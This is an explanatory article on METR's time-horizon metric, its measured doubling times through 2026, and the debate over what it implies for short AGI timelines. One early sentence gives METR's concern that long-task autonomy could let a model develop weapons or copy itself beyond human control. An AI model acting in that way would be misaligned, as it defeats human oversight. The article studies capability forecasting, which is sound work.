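# METR's time-horizon trend as a basis for short AI timelines

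## What did METR measure, and why does it bear on AI timelines?

An AI system's time horizon measures how difficult a task it can manage, with difficulty defined as the time a skilled person needs for the task. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people an hour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) called the chart of that growth "the most famous chart in AI". Many forecasters, especially those who work on AI safety, now start from the chart when they estimate when AI will match or replace skilled researchers.

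METR (pronounced "meter", and short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Its stated purpose is to help companies and the wider society understand what these models can do and what risks they pose. Some of this work takes place before a model's release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), for example, lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. Autonomy matters a great deal to such assessments because a model that can carry out a long piece of work alone might, as Kwa and colleagues warn, develop weapons or copy itself beyond human control, whereas a model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answers.

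AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. That level may be the ability to do an AI researcher's job, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Short timelines put the date within a few years, which would leave little time for safety research and regulation. Forecasters had considered the length of tasks well before METR measured it. Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith had related the computing power used to train a model to the length of the tasks it would have to master to transform society, and Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. Kwa and colleagues set out to supply the series of measurements that these proposals lacked.

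### Why benchmarks could not supply a trend

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model attempts. Models soon get nearly everything right, often within a year or two. The benchmark is then "saturated", meaning that scores can rise no further, and someone has to write a harder one, whose scores have no fixed relation to the old ones. This limits forecasting, because nobody can extrapolate scores on a test that does not exist yet. Steve Newman points out in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that someone who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 could perhaps have guessed the scores of 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

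Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare models as far apart as OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and o1, its 2024 "reasoning" model. No single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for o1. Test-makers had also picked questions because current models got them wrong, which biases any comparison with people.

METR measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, a unit that applies to any task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement that accompanied METR's paper in March 2025, explains why the group focused on length. AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) appeared to fail more often because they could not string together a long series of actions than because they lacked knowledge or skill.

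A task is long in this sense only if people can't divide the work among themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its current values, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. The typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

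### From timed people to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about thirty hours. A one-minute task is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. RE-Bench contributed seven open-ended machine-learning research problems that each take about a working day.

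METR wrote the other 66 tasks itself. Each is a single step that takes a software developer one to thirty seconds, such as choosing from four file names the one most likely to contain a password. The six-year trend depends on these tasks. In a first, exploratory round, METR tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on the longer tasks alone. The horizon doubled about every six months over the two years, but about every three months across the 2024 models alone. These estimates differ too much to support a forecast. METR needed to include older models, but they failed at everything that takes a person more than a minute, so it added short tasks that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could sometimes complete.

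METR then measured how long the tasks take people, using more than 800 timed attempts, which it calls baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, these people were professionals with an average of about five years' experience in their field. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks.

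METR usually took the human time of a task to be the geometric mean of the successful baselines, which for n attempts is the nth root of the product of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which each doubling of task length counts equally. METR left out failed attempts and had to estimate the times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, both of which limit the precision of the results. RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so METR fixed their human time at eight hours and set the standard for success at the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours.

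The models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Each model ran inside a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results, so it could write code, run it and react to errors much as the human test-takers did. Software scored the attempts. METR converted each score to success or failure, using human performance as the threshold, so a model that completed most of a long task normally got no credit.

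For each model this produced a success rate on every task, high on the short ones and low on the long ones. Through these points the authors drew a success curve of the kind statisticians call logistic. It is simplest to write in terms of log-odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is likelier. The curve is then

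log-odds of success = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where t is the human time of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The computer finds the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h the bracket is zero, the odds are even, and the probability is one half, which is why h deserves its name. With logarithms to base 2, the bracket simply counts how many doublings separate the task from the horizon.

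Suppose a hypothetical model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.7. A 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, a probability of about 80%.

| Human time of task | Doublings below (+) or above (−) the horizon | Log-odds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | +2 | 1.4 | about 80% |
| 30 minutes | +1 | 0.7 | about 67% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
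| 2 hours | −1 | −0.7 | about 33% |
| 4 hours | −2 | −1.4 | about 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is therefore about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. These numbers are invented, but they are close to those of a real model. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the best performer in the original study, has horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and around 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of almost exactly 0.7.

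Psychologists use a very similar curve to score exams, in what they call item response theory. They infer how hard a question is from test takers' answers, and the resulting ability scores are abstract numbers. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes people, so a model's ability is expressed in minutes and nobody has to recalculate it when another model is added. This method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which was true on the whole. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people under four minutes, and succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks of more than about four hours. Across the suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success. The relationship is less neat for individual tasks. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every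 time at roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon is therefore largely an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, rather than a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

The last step produced the famous chart. METR plotted each model as a point, with its release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical, and fitted a straight line through the points. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. The slope gives the number of doublings per year, and its inverse is the doubling time.

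### The result of March 2025

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. The horizon was about five minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, 39 minutes for o1, and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 (the abstract gives "around 50"). The increase from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly eleven doublings in six years. The fitted line gives a similar pace of one doubling every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

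An exponential curve fitted these points very well, while a linear and a hyperbolic one fitted them badly. METR also repeated the analysis without the short tasks it had written itself. Using only the longer tasks and the models since 2023, it found a doubling time of 191 days, so the short tasks had not produced the trend. The 80% horizon was much shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 213 days. METR noted in this first paper that growth might have sped up in 2024, and later measurements strengthened that suspicion.

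They then extended the trend line to a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because Ngo had argued that an AI able to outdo most experts given a month of work would also be able to write large software applications and make new scientific discoveries. They also reasoned that a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as people do. Their central estimate was that the trend would reach this horizon in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The abstract predicted that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that now take people a month, if "these results generalize to real-world software tasks". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the version that appeared at the machine-learning conference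 NeurIPS, kept this condition word for word, although by then the leading model was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of around 110 minutes.

The forecast depends heavily on this condition. The interval of a little over two years accounts only for noise in past data. It excludes the chance that the growth rate will change and the chance that the benchmark tasks are a poor guide to real ones, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two. METR's announcement was less cautious than the paper. In the summary, METR predicted that agents would be able to do software tasks that take humans days or weeks in under five years, without mentioning whether the results would generalise. In the conclusion, it did make the prediction conditional on the trend continuing, but it referred to "month-long projects" without specifying software.

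*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported a revised suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had warned that the capabilities that matter for AI research had become harder to measure. The method described here is still the reference for the later versions.

### Why hours of human work suggest a date

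Forecasters like the time horizon mainly because it corresponds to something outside the benchmark, which a score of 70% does not. A horizon of 167 hours corresponds to about a month of one person's full-time work. Everyone has some idea of how long the pieces of a job take, so anyone can pick a task length that seems to matter, follow the trend line until it reaches that length, and read off the year.

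METR's measurements bear especially directly on AI research. The tasks in the suite are largely programming and machine learning, and those from RE-Bench are meant to resemble the daily work of a research engineer at an AI company. Automated AI research is also the milestone many safety researchers care about most, because AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and they expected it to shorten the remaining wait for a one-month horizon. One forum writer went further in *METR Time Horizons*, taking the faster growth that METR reported in January 2026 as "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI".

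Because the trend is so steep, errors in the measured horizons would shift such dates less than one might expect. If METR had overstated every horizon tenfold, the month-long horizon would arrive about two years late, since a factor of ten is a little more than three doublings at seven months each. An error in the doubling time can matter much more. In the paper's example, a forecaster who starts from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days needs about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, to reach one month. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

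The slope is also what METR measured best. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy for AI, the horizons of all models rise together, which shifts the line up but barely changes its slope. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the slope and the date at which the line reaches a one-month horizon were the numbers most worth estimating, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less. This is a good defence of the line as a description of the benchmark, but it doesn't help if the growth rate changes, or if real research differs from the benchmark in a way that matters more as tasks get longer.

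Newman thought most readers had wrongly taken the METR paper to confirm AGI within five years. In his view it gave little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The tasks came from the fields in which language models are strongest, and all were tidy and self-contained, with a clear criterion of success. He granted that the trend might well hold for such work, but an AI that can do a month of programming in 2030 might still be poor at other things, and might be improving at them more slowly. He was right about what the paper had established by 2025. Kwa and colleagues had noted in a footnote that their forecast was for a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is not the same as Ngo's one-month AGI.

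### What the horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. The most common mistake is to think that a model with a two-hour horizon works for two hours. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. Running all night on a hard problem and failing would not raise an agent's horizon.

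The two hours are also a newcomer's time, not an experienced employee's. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a new hire or a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knew the project would often need far less time. So a model with an eight-hour horizon has not caught up with a day's work by the person who normally does the job. Most jobs also involve other people, and goals that no program can score.

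A 50% horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time, so it also shouldn't be read as the longest job one can safely hand over. Kwa points out that some tasks, where errors are harmful or hard to detect, are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the invented curve above, which has a one-hour horizon, a 98% success rate corresponds to tasks of little more than a minute. METR can't reliably measure horizons at such high success rates, because it has too few tasks and a few faulty ones would spoil the result.

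Forecasters of automated research want to know how much a model with, say, a ten-hour horizon would speed up research, but they cannot work this out from the horizon alone. Kwa explains that they would also need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand. He adds that twice the horizon does not mean twice the automation. A person may have to step in half as often with a better model, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and may each take longer to fix.

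## How fast has the time horizon grown?

The best model METR had measured by February 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. A model released in November 2025 reached about five hours, and one released in February 2026 reached about twelve. By November 2026, press accounts reported a time horizon of about one work week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

METR changed its tasks twice, so the table below lists each value under the task suite used to measure it. TH1 is the set of 170 tasks from the original paper, TH1.1 is the January 2026 revision, and TH2 is the November 2026 suite, which has much longer tasks. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

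| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min (4.2–18.1) | 5 min (3–10) | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min | about 40 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | – |
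| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | – | at least 16 hours | – |
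| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | – | about a work week |

Most of the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's announcement of TH1.1 and predate a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to a fifth. Lee took the later figure for o1 from METR's chart in April 2026, and described Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. The exact interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after joining METR.

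### Seven months, four months or three

Seven months is still the best-known estimate of the doubling time, but it is now the longest of several. In January 2026 METR published estimates from trends fitted with three different starting years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave an estimate for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic gave a rounder figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The newest estimate is from Kinniment and colleagues, in METR's report of 20 November. The last column below converts each doubling time into the growth it implies over a year.

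| Source | What it covers | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | TH1, models since 2019 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
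| METR, January 2026 | TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, May 2026 | 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | frontier horizon | about 4 months | 8 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | TH2 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows elevenfold, while one that doubles every three months grows 256-fold.

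Much of the spread comes from the starting year, because the horizon has not grown at a steady rate since 2019. It doubled almost seven times in the four years between GPT-2, at about two seconds, and the first GPT-4, at three and a half minutes, or once every seven months and a little over. The frontier then barely rose for most of 2023, and the March and November versions of GPT-4 have nearly the same horizon on TH1.1. From GPT-4o, at 5 minutes in May 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon doubled six times in about eighteen months, or once every three months.

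A fit from 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. A fit from 2023 drops the slow early climb but keeps the pause after GPT-4, and a fit from 2024 leaves out the pause as well. The pause alone has a large effect. Measured from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the average doubling took about 151 days; measured from the November version, it took about 116, although the two versions have almost the same horizon. (METR fits a line through all the frontier models instead of joining two of them, so its own figures differ somewhat.)

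The choice of starting year involves a tradeoff. The long fit covers about six years of releases, so one or two unusual models affect it less, but it measures the average pace since 2019, and forecasters want the pace from now on. The short fit is closer to that but uses few models. METR had only 11 frontier models on TH1.1 in total. It gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023, but none for its fits to data since 2024.

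The time horizon may also be an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Instead, it fitted a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, a task that takes people much longer is only slightly harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

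Models crossed this stretch in 2024, from GPT-4o at 5 minutes to o1 at about 40, so a fit that starts in 2024 includes three doublings that may have been unusually easy. This is a reason to distrust the 89-day figure as a measure of how fast AI improved. But it doesn't explain all of the acceleration, because growth stayed fast beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian's curve is close to straight. The time horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to five hours and twenty minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration in three of the metrics it examined, concentrated in programming and mathematics.

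Errors in the human times, by contrast, seem to matter little to the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried uncertainty in those times through to the trend. No variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, whereas starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves it. The reanalysis does not settle whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, their times would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional. The horizons of recent models would then be too low relative to those of older ones, and the true growth would be faster. METR has not published the data needed to check this, and ErnestScribbler asks for it.

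The later estimates of the doubling time, from 3.6 to 4.2 months, fall between METR's two TH1.1 fits for recent years. The institute's use of the 80% horizon only slightly weakens the comparison, since the original paper found nearly the same doubling time at both success rates. The four-month figure is now common enough that some reports mistakenly attribute it to METR's earlier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the finding of METR's original plot, but the original finding was seven months.

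### How METR revised the measurements

For models since 2023, METR's TH1 suite gives a doubling time of 165 days and its TH1.1 suite gives 131 days. The starting year can't explain the difference, because both estimates cover the same period. METR calls progress under TH1.1 20% more rapid, but it is the doubling time that is about 20% shorter, which means about 25% more doublings per year.

To build TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks from the HCAST collection, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The added tasks already existed but had not yet passed METR's quality checks. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or made it easy for a model to score well without doing the work. METR mainly wanted to measure stronger models, because TH1 had too few long tasks to show how good the newest ones were. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its central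 value under TH1, and the extra long tasks in TH1.1 reduced that to 2.3 times.

The revision lowered the time-horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Because the estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the trend became steeper and the doubling time shortened, although the models themselves had not changed.

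METR had also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This could have altered the results, since the software around a model affects how well it performs. To check, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, with o3's horizon falling from 94 minutes to 78 under Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks under both systems and got almost the same results, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. METR concluded that the tasks and random variation accounted for most of the change.

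METR considers TH1.1 the better suite, and the removal of faulty tasks supports that view. It also thinks, however, that the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so that the two suites measure slightly different trends. The new doubling time of 131 days lies inside the confidence interval of the old estimate of 165 days, but that interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites overlap heavily, so a shift of this size suggests that task selection matters a good deal.

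The revision left the doubling time for the full period since 2019 at 196 days, partly because much of the data is the same. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed considerable changes to the scaffold. It combined their old values with the new ones for later models, and the points fitted a straight line slightly less well than before.

Within weeks, METR made a smaller revision to correct an error in its modelling. The correction, described in its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This has only a minor effect on the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace. Even if the whole cut applied to Opus 4.5 and none to GPT-4o, the average doubling time between the two would lengthen only from 93 days to about 99. METR's chart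 still showed 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in April, after the correction.

By then the bigger problem was that the suite had too few tasks hard enough to challenge the models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated and said the method would need still longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current suite. Above that level, the chart could show that new models were better than old ones, but not by how much. Estimates of the growth rate from mid-2026 therefore rely on earlier models, whose horizons were below that limit.

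METR responded with TH2, which adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended work, on some of which models did much worse than on programming. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and Newsroom America describes the finding as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. The earlier evidence for a fast pace depended on a handful of values near the top of a saturated suite, so the pace might have been an artifact of the suite, and Lee said in April that nobody could tell. A similar pace on longer tasks makes that explanation less likely. The TH2 values are still not directly comparable with the earlier ones, since a previous change of tasks moved GPT-5's horizon by half.

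### The 2025 forecast against later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. If the horizon had then doubled every seven months, the pace Kwa and colleagues had found, it would have reached 3.3 hours a year later. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 8 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released almost exactly a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

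The seven-month forecast was too slow. Its figure for Opus 4.6 is below even the bottom of that model's interval, 5.3 hours. The starting value was uncertain too, and seven-month doublings from 106 minutes, the top of the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lead to 5.8 hours, just inside the range for Opus 4.6. But that pairs the highest plausible value for one model with nearly the lowest for the other. METR tested both on largely the same tasks, so if those tasks overstated one model's horizon, they probably overstated the other's as well.

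It is harder to say how much too slow that rate is. The doubling time over that year was nearly five months if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, under two months if it had a horizon of 66 hours, and a little over three months at the central value of 12 hours. A four-month doubling time is well within this range, but so are several other rates.

Cotra's predictions are a second test, and she made them knowing that growth might have sped up. In January 2026 the leading model, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. She estimated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 to allow for faster growth. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally. If GPT-6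 Astra's work-week horizon means about 40 hours, the model reached the upper end of her range when it was released in September, almost four months before the end of the year.

The same model allows a rough check on the doubling times METR published in January. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the time horizon would reach about 14 hours by September 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, about 24 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and about 48 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The end value of 40 hours is between the two higher projections and well above the lowest. However, the starting value comes from TH1.1, before the March correction, and the end value comes from TH2. The comparison can therefore rule out the 196-day doubling time more safely than it can choose between the other two.

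The 2025 forecast correctly predicted that time horizons would keep growing exponentially, and extending the trend line gave better predictions than expecting horizons to level off after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But growth was faster than forecast, and every later estimate of the recent doubling time falls below the original 95% interval. Kwa and colleagues had not included a possible change in the growth rate in their interval for when horizons would reach one month. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about two doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would arrive in the spring of 2027, more than two years before the original central estimate.

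The new date has the same weaknesses as the old one. It assumes that the latest growth rate will continue, and it applies to real software work only if progress on METR's tasks carries over to it.

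## How did safety researchers and others take up the trend?

People outside METR have used the trend in three ways. Most cite the chart as a sign that AI is improving fast, which requires believing only that the line climbs steeply. Others choose their own doubling time and end point and extend the line to get a date. This also requires believing that the growth rate will last and that the benchmark resembles the work in question. A few forecasters combine the trend in a model with things the chart leaves out, such as the help that AI gives to AI research, which adds further assumptions.

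When METR announced its results in March 2025, it also released its data, its analysis code and the software it had used for the tests. Kwa and colleagues encouraged others to repeat or extend the study, because they thought this would help people forecast AI's effects on the real world.

### The first readers

The same month, the result reached LessWrong, where many people who work on AI safety discuss timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now". He departed from METR's trend, however, by expecting each doubling to take about 10% less time than the last. In a quick calculation, he and his colleague Eli Lifland got AGI in 2028. One of METR's authors largely agreed, but explained that the team had left such a curve out of the paper because they would have had to guess whether the doublings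 would shorten by 10% or by 20%.

A few weeks later Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that drew much attention. In it, AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027 and starts to speed up AI research. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual work, follows before 2030. Their group, the AI Futures Project, explained in the blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* how the forecast behind the scenario used METR's trend. Critics had accused them of relying too much on straight lines, and they partly agreed, writing that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start".

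Several forecasters estimated how fast horizons would double, how long a horizon a superhuman programmer would need, and whether growth would speed up. A simulation then converted their answers into dates. The median date for superhuman programmers was October 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, and December 2028 for Lifland. The average from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was January 2032. These dates span more than four years even though the forecasters all had the same chart, so their own judgments greatly affected the result.

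### "Insane" reactions

Soon afterwards a LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, attacked how the forum's members were using the chart, with *AI 2027* as the main target. Its author was not criticizing METR, and counted the chart among the few things in two years that had pointed toward shorter timelines. The complaint was that people who already believed in AGI before 2030 wanted a straight line to justify the belief, and this one didn't. The line reached a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The author argued that important new ideas take people at least a month, and perhaps as long as a PhD thesis, which suggested human-level AI some time in the 2030s.

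Believers in earlier dates answered that AI would first automate programming, which would speed up AI research and bring the later milestones closer. The author replied that this was no longer an extrapolation, because it relied on a theory of how AI research works, in which fast trial and error on current methods is enough to reach AGI. Someone who doubted that theory, the author argued, would find no reason in the chart to believe it. This fairly describes *AI 2027*, in which the AI Futures Project openly added such a speedup to the trend.

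The post's other objections were weaker. One was that the line has few points. Another was that METR had put ordinary language models, which seemed to have stalled at horizons of a few minutes around 2023, on the same line as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A commenter pointed out that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither a reasoning model, had horizons of 18 and 28 minutes, compared with nine for GPT-4o. Ordinary models had therefore kept improving, though the commenter agreed that reasoning models had sped up progress.

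Two of the scenario's authors also replied. Lifland pointed to the group's published timelines forecast, which gives their reasons for departing from METR's line. The post's author then admitted that singling out the scenario had been a mistake, since the METR result did not seem to play a prominent part in it. The other scenario author agreed, and added that *AI 2027* had been "all but finalized" before METR's report came out. This seems to conflict slightly with the AI Futures Project's blog post, in which METR's trend is the first ingredient of the forecast and the group names the scenario after seeing the simulations peak in 2027. The two accounts may still be compatible, because Jurkovic worked at METR and some people outside it had seen preliminary results. Kokotajlo's group already expected AGI soon, before METR published anything, but the chart gave them a way to calculate and defend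 a date.

When asked whether the METR result should make the group expect AGI later, one co-author of the scenario replied that it had. He wrote that he felt "slightly relieved" when he saw the graph. His median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing and had since moved to 2028, although most of that change had other causes.

The post's author worried less about whether AGI would arrive by 2030 than about how people would act on that belief. Those who are nearly certain of it may neglect slower investments, such as a career or influence in established institutions, that would pay off if AGI came in 2040. They would also look foolish if 2030 passed without it. In 2026 the author added a note at the top of the post, "It looks like I was wrong!", without specifying what about. By then the time horizon had grown faster than the trend line discussed in the post, but this does not refute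 the argument that a one-month horizon on programming tasks is different from AGI.

### Newman's reading, and how people changed their minds

Steve Newman made a more careful version of the same case in May 2025, arguing that readers had mistaken the METR study for a forecast of AGI within five years. In the LessWrong version of his Second Thoughts essay, *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, he illustrated how the mistake spread with a *Nature* article headed "AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks". The passage he quoted did not contain the words "software engineering". He wrote that a casual reader could come away expecting AI to do almost any intellectual task by 2029.

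Newman then estimated how much later the date would be under stricter requirements. He wanted AI to succeed 80% of the time, which divides the horizon by about five, and to be compared with people who already know the project. In a small METR experiment, outside contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as METR staff on tasks from the staff's ordinary work. Together the two corrections shrink the horizon by a factor of 25 to 90, or about 4.5 to 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of roughly 2.7 to 3.8 years, which Newman put at "over three years". Allowing for messier tasks and for work other than programming, he arrived at ten years or more for AI that matches people across a broad range of work.

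One commenter thought the correction for context was too large. A newcomer may need many times as long as an insider for a ten-minute task, but on a month-long project the time spent learning the background is a smaller share of the work. The commenter guessed that a newcomer would need two months for such a project, or perhaps six in a difficult field, while Newman's factor implied 5 to 18 months. Newman agreed that the gap should shrink as tasks get longer.

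His estimate also depended on the doubling time. He had planned to conclude that AGI almost certainly could not arrive within five years, until he noticed that recent models were ahead of the long-run trend. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the same corrections would add about one and a half to two years to the forecast.

Another commenter rejected Newman's claim that the study provided little evidence about AGI beyond counting against the most aggressive forecasts. The commenter argued that if AI could do a month of self-contained programming, AGI within a few more years would look much more plausible. The commenter added that anyone who would have lengthened their timelines on hearing that month-long tasks were twenty years away has to shorten them, at least by comparison, on hearing that such tasks are five years away. Otherwise they would be counting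 the evidence only when it favored longer timelines.

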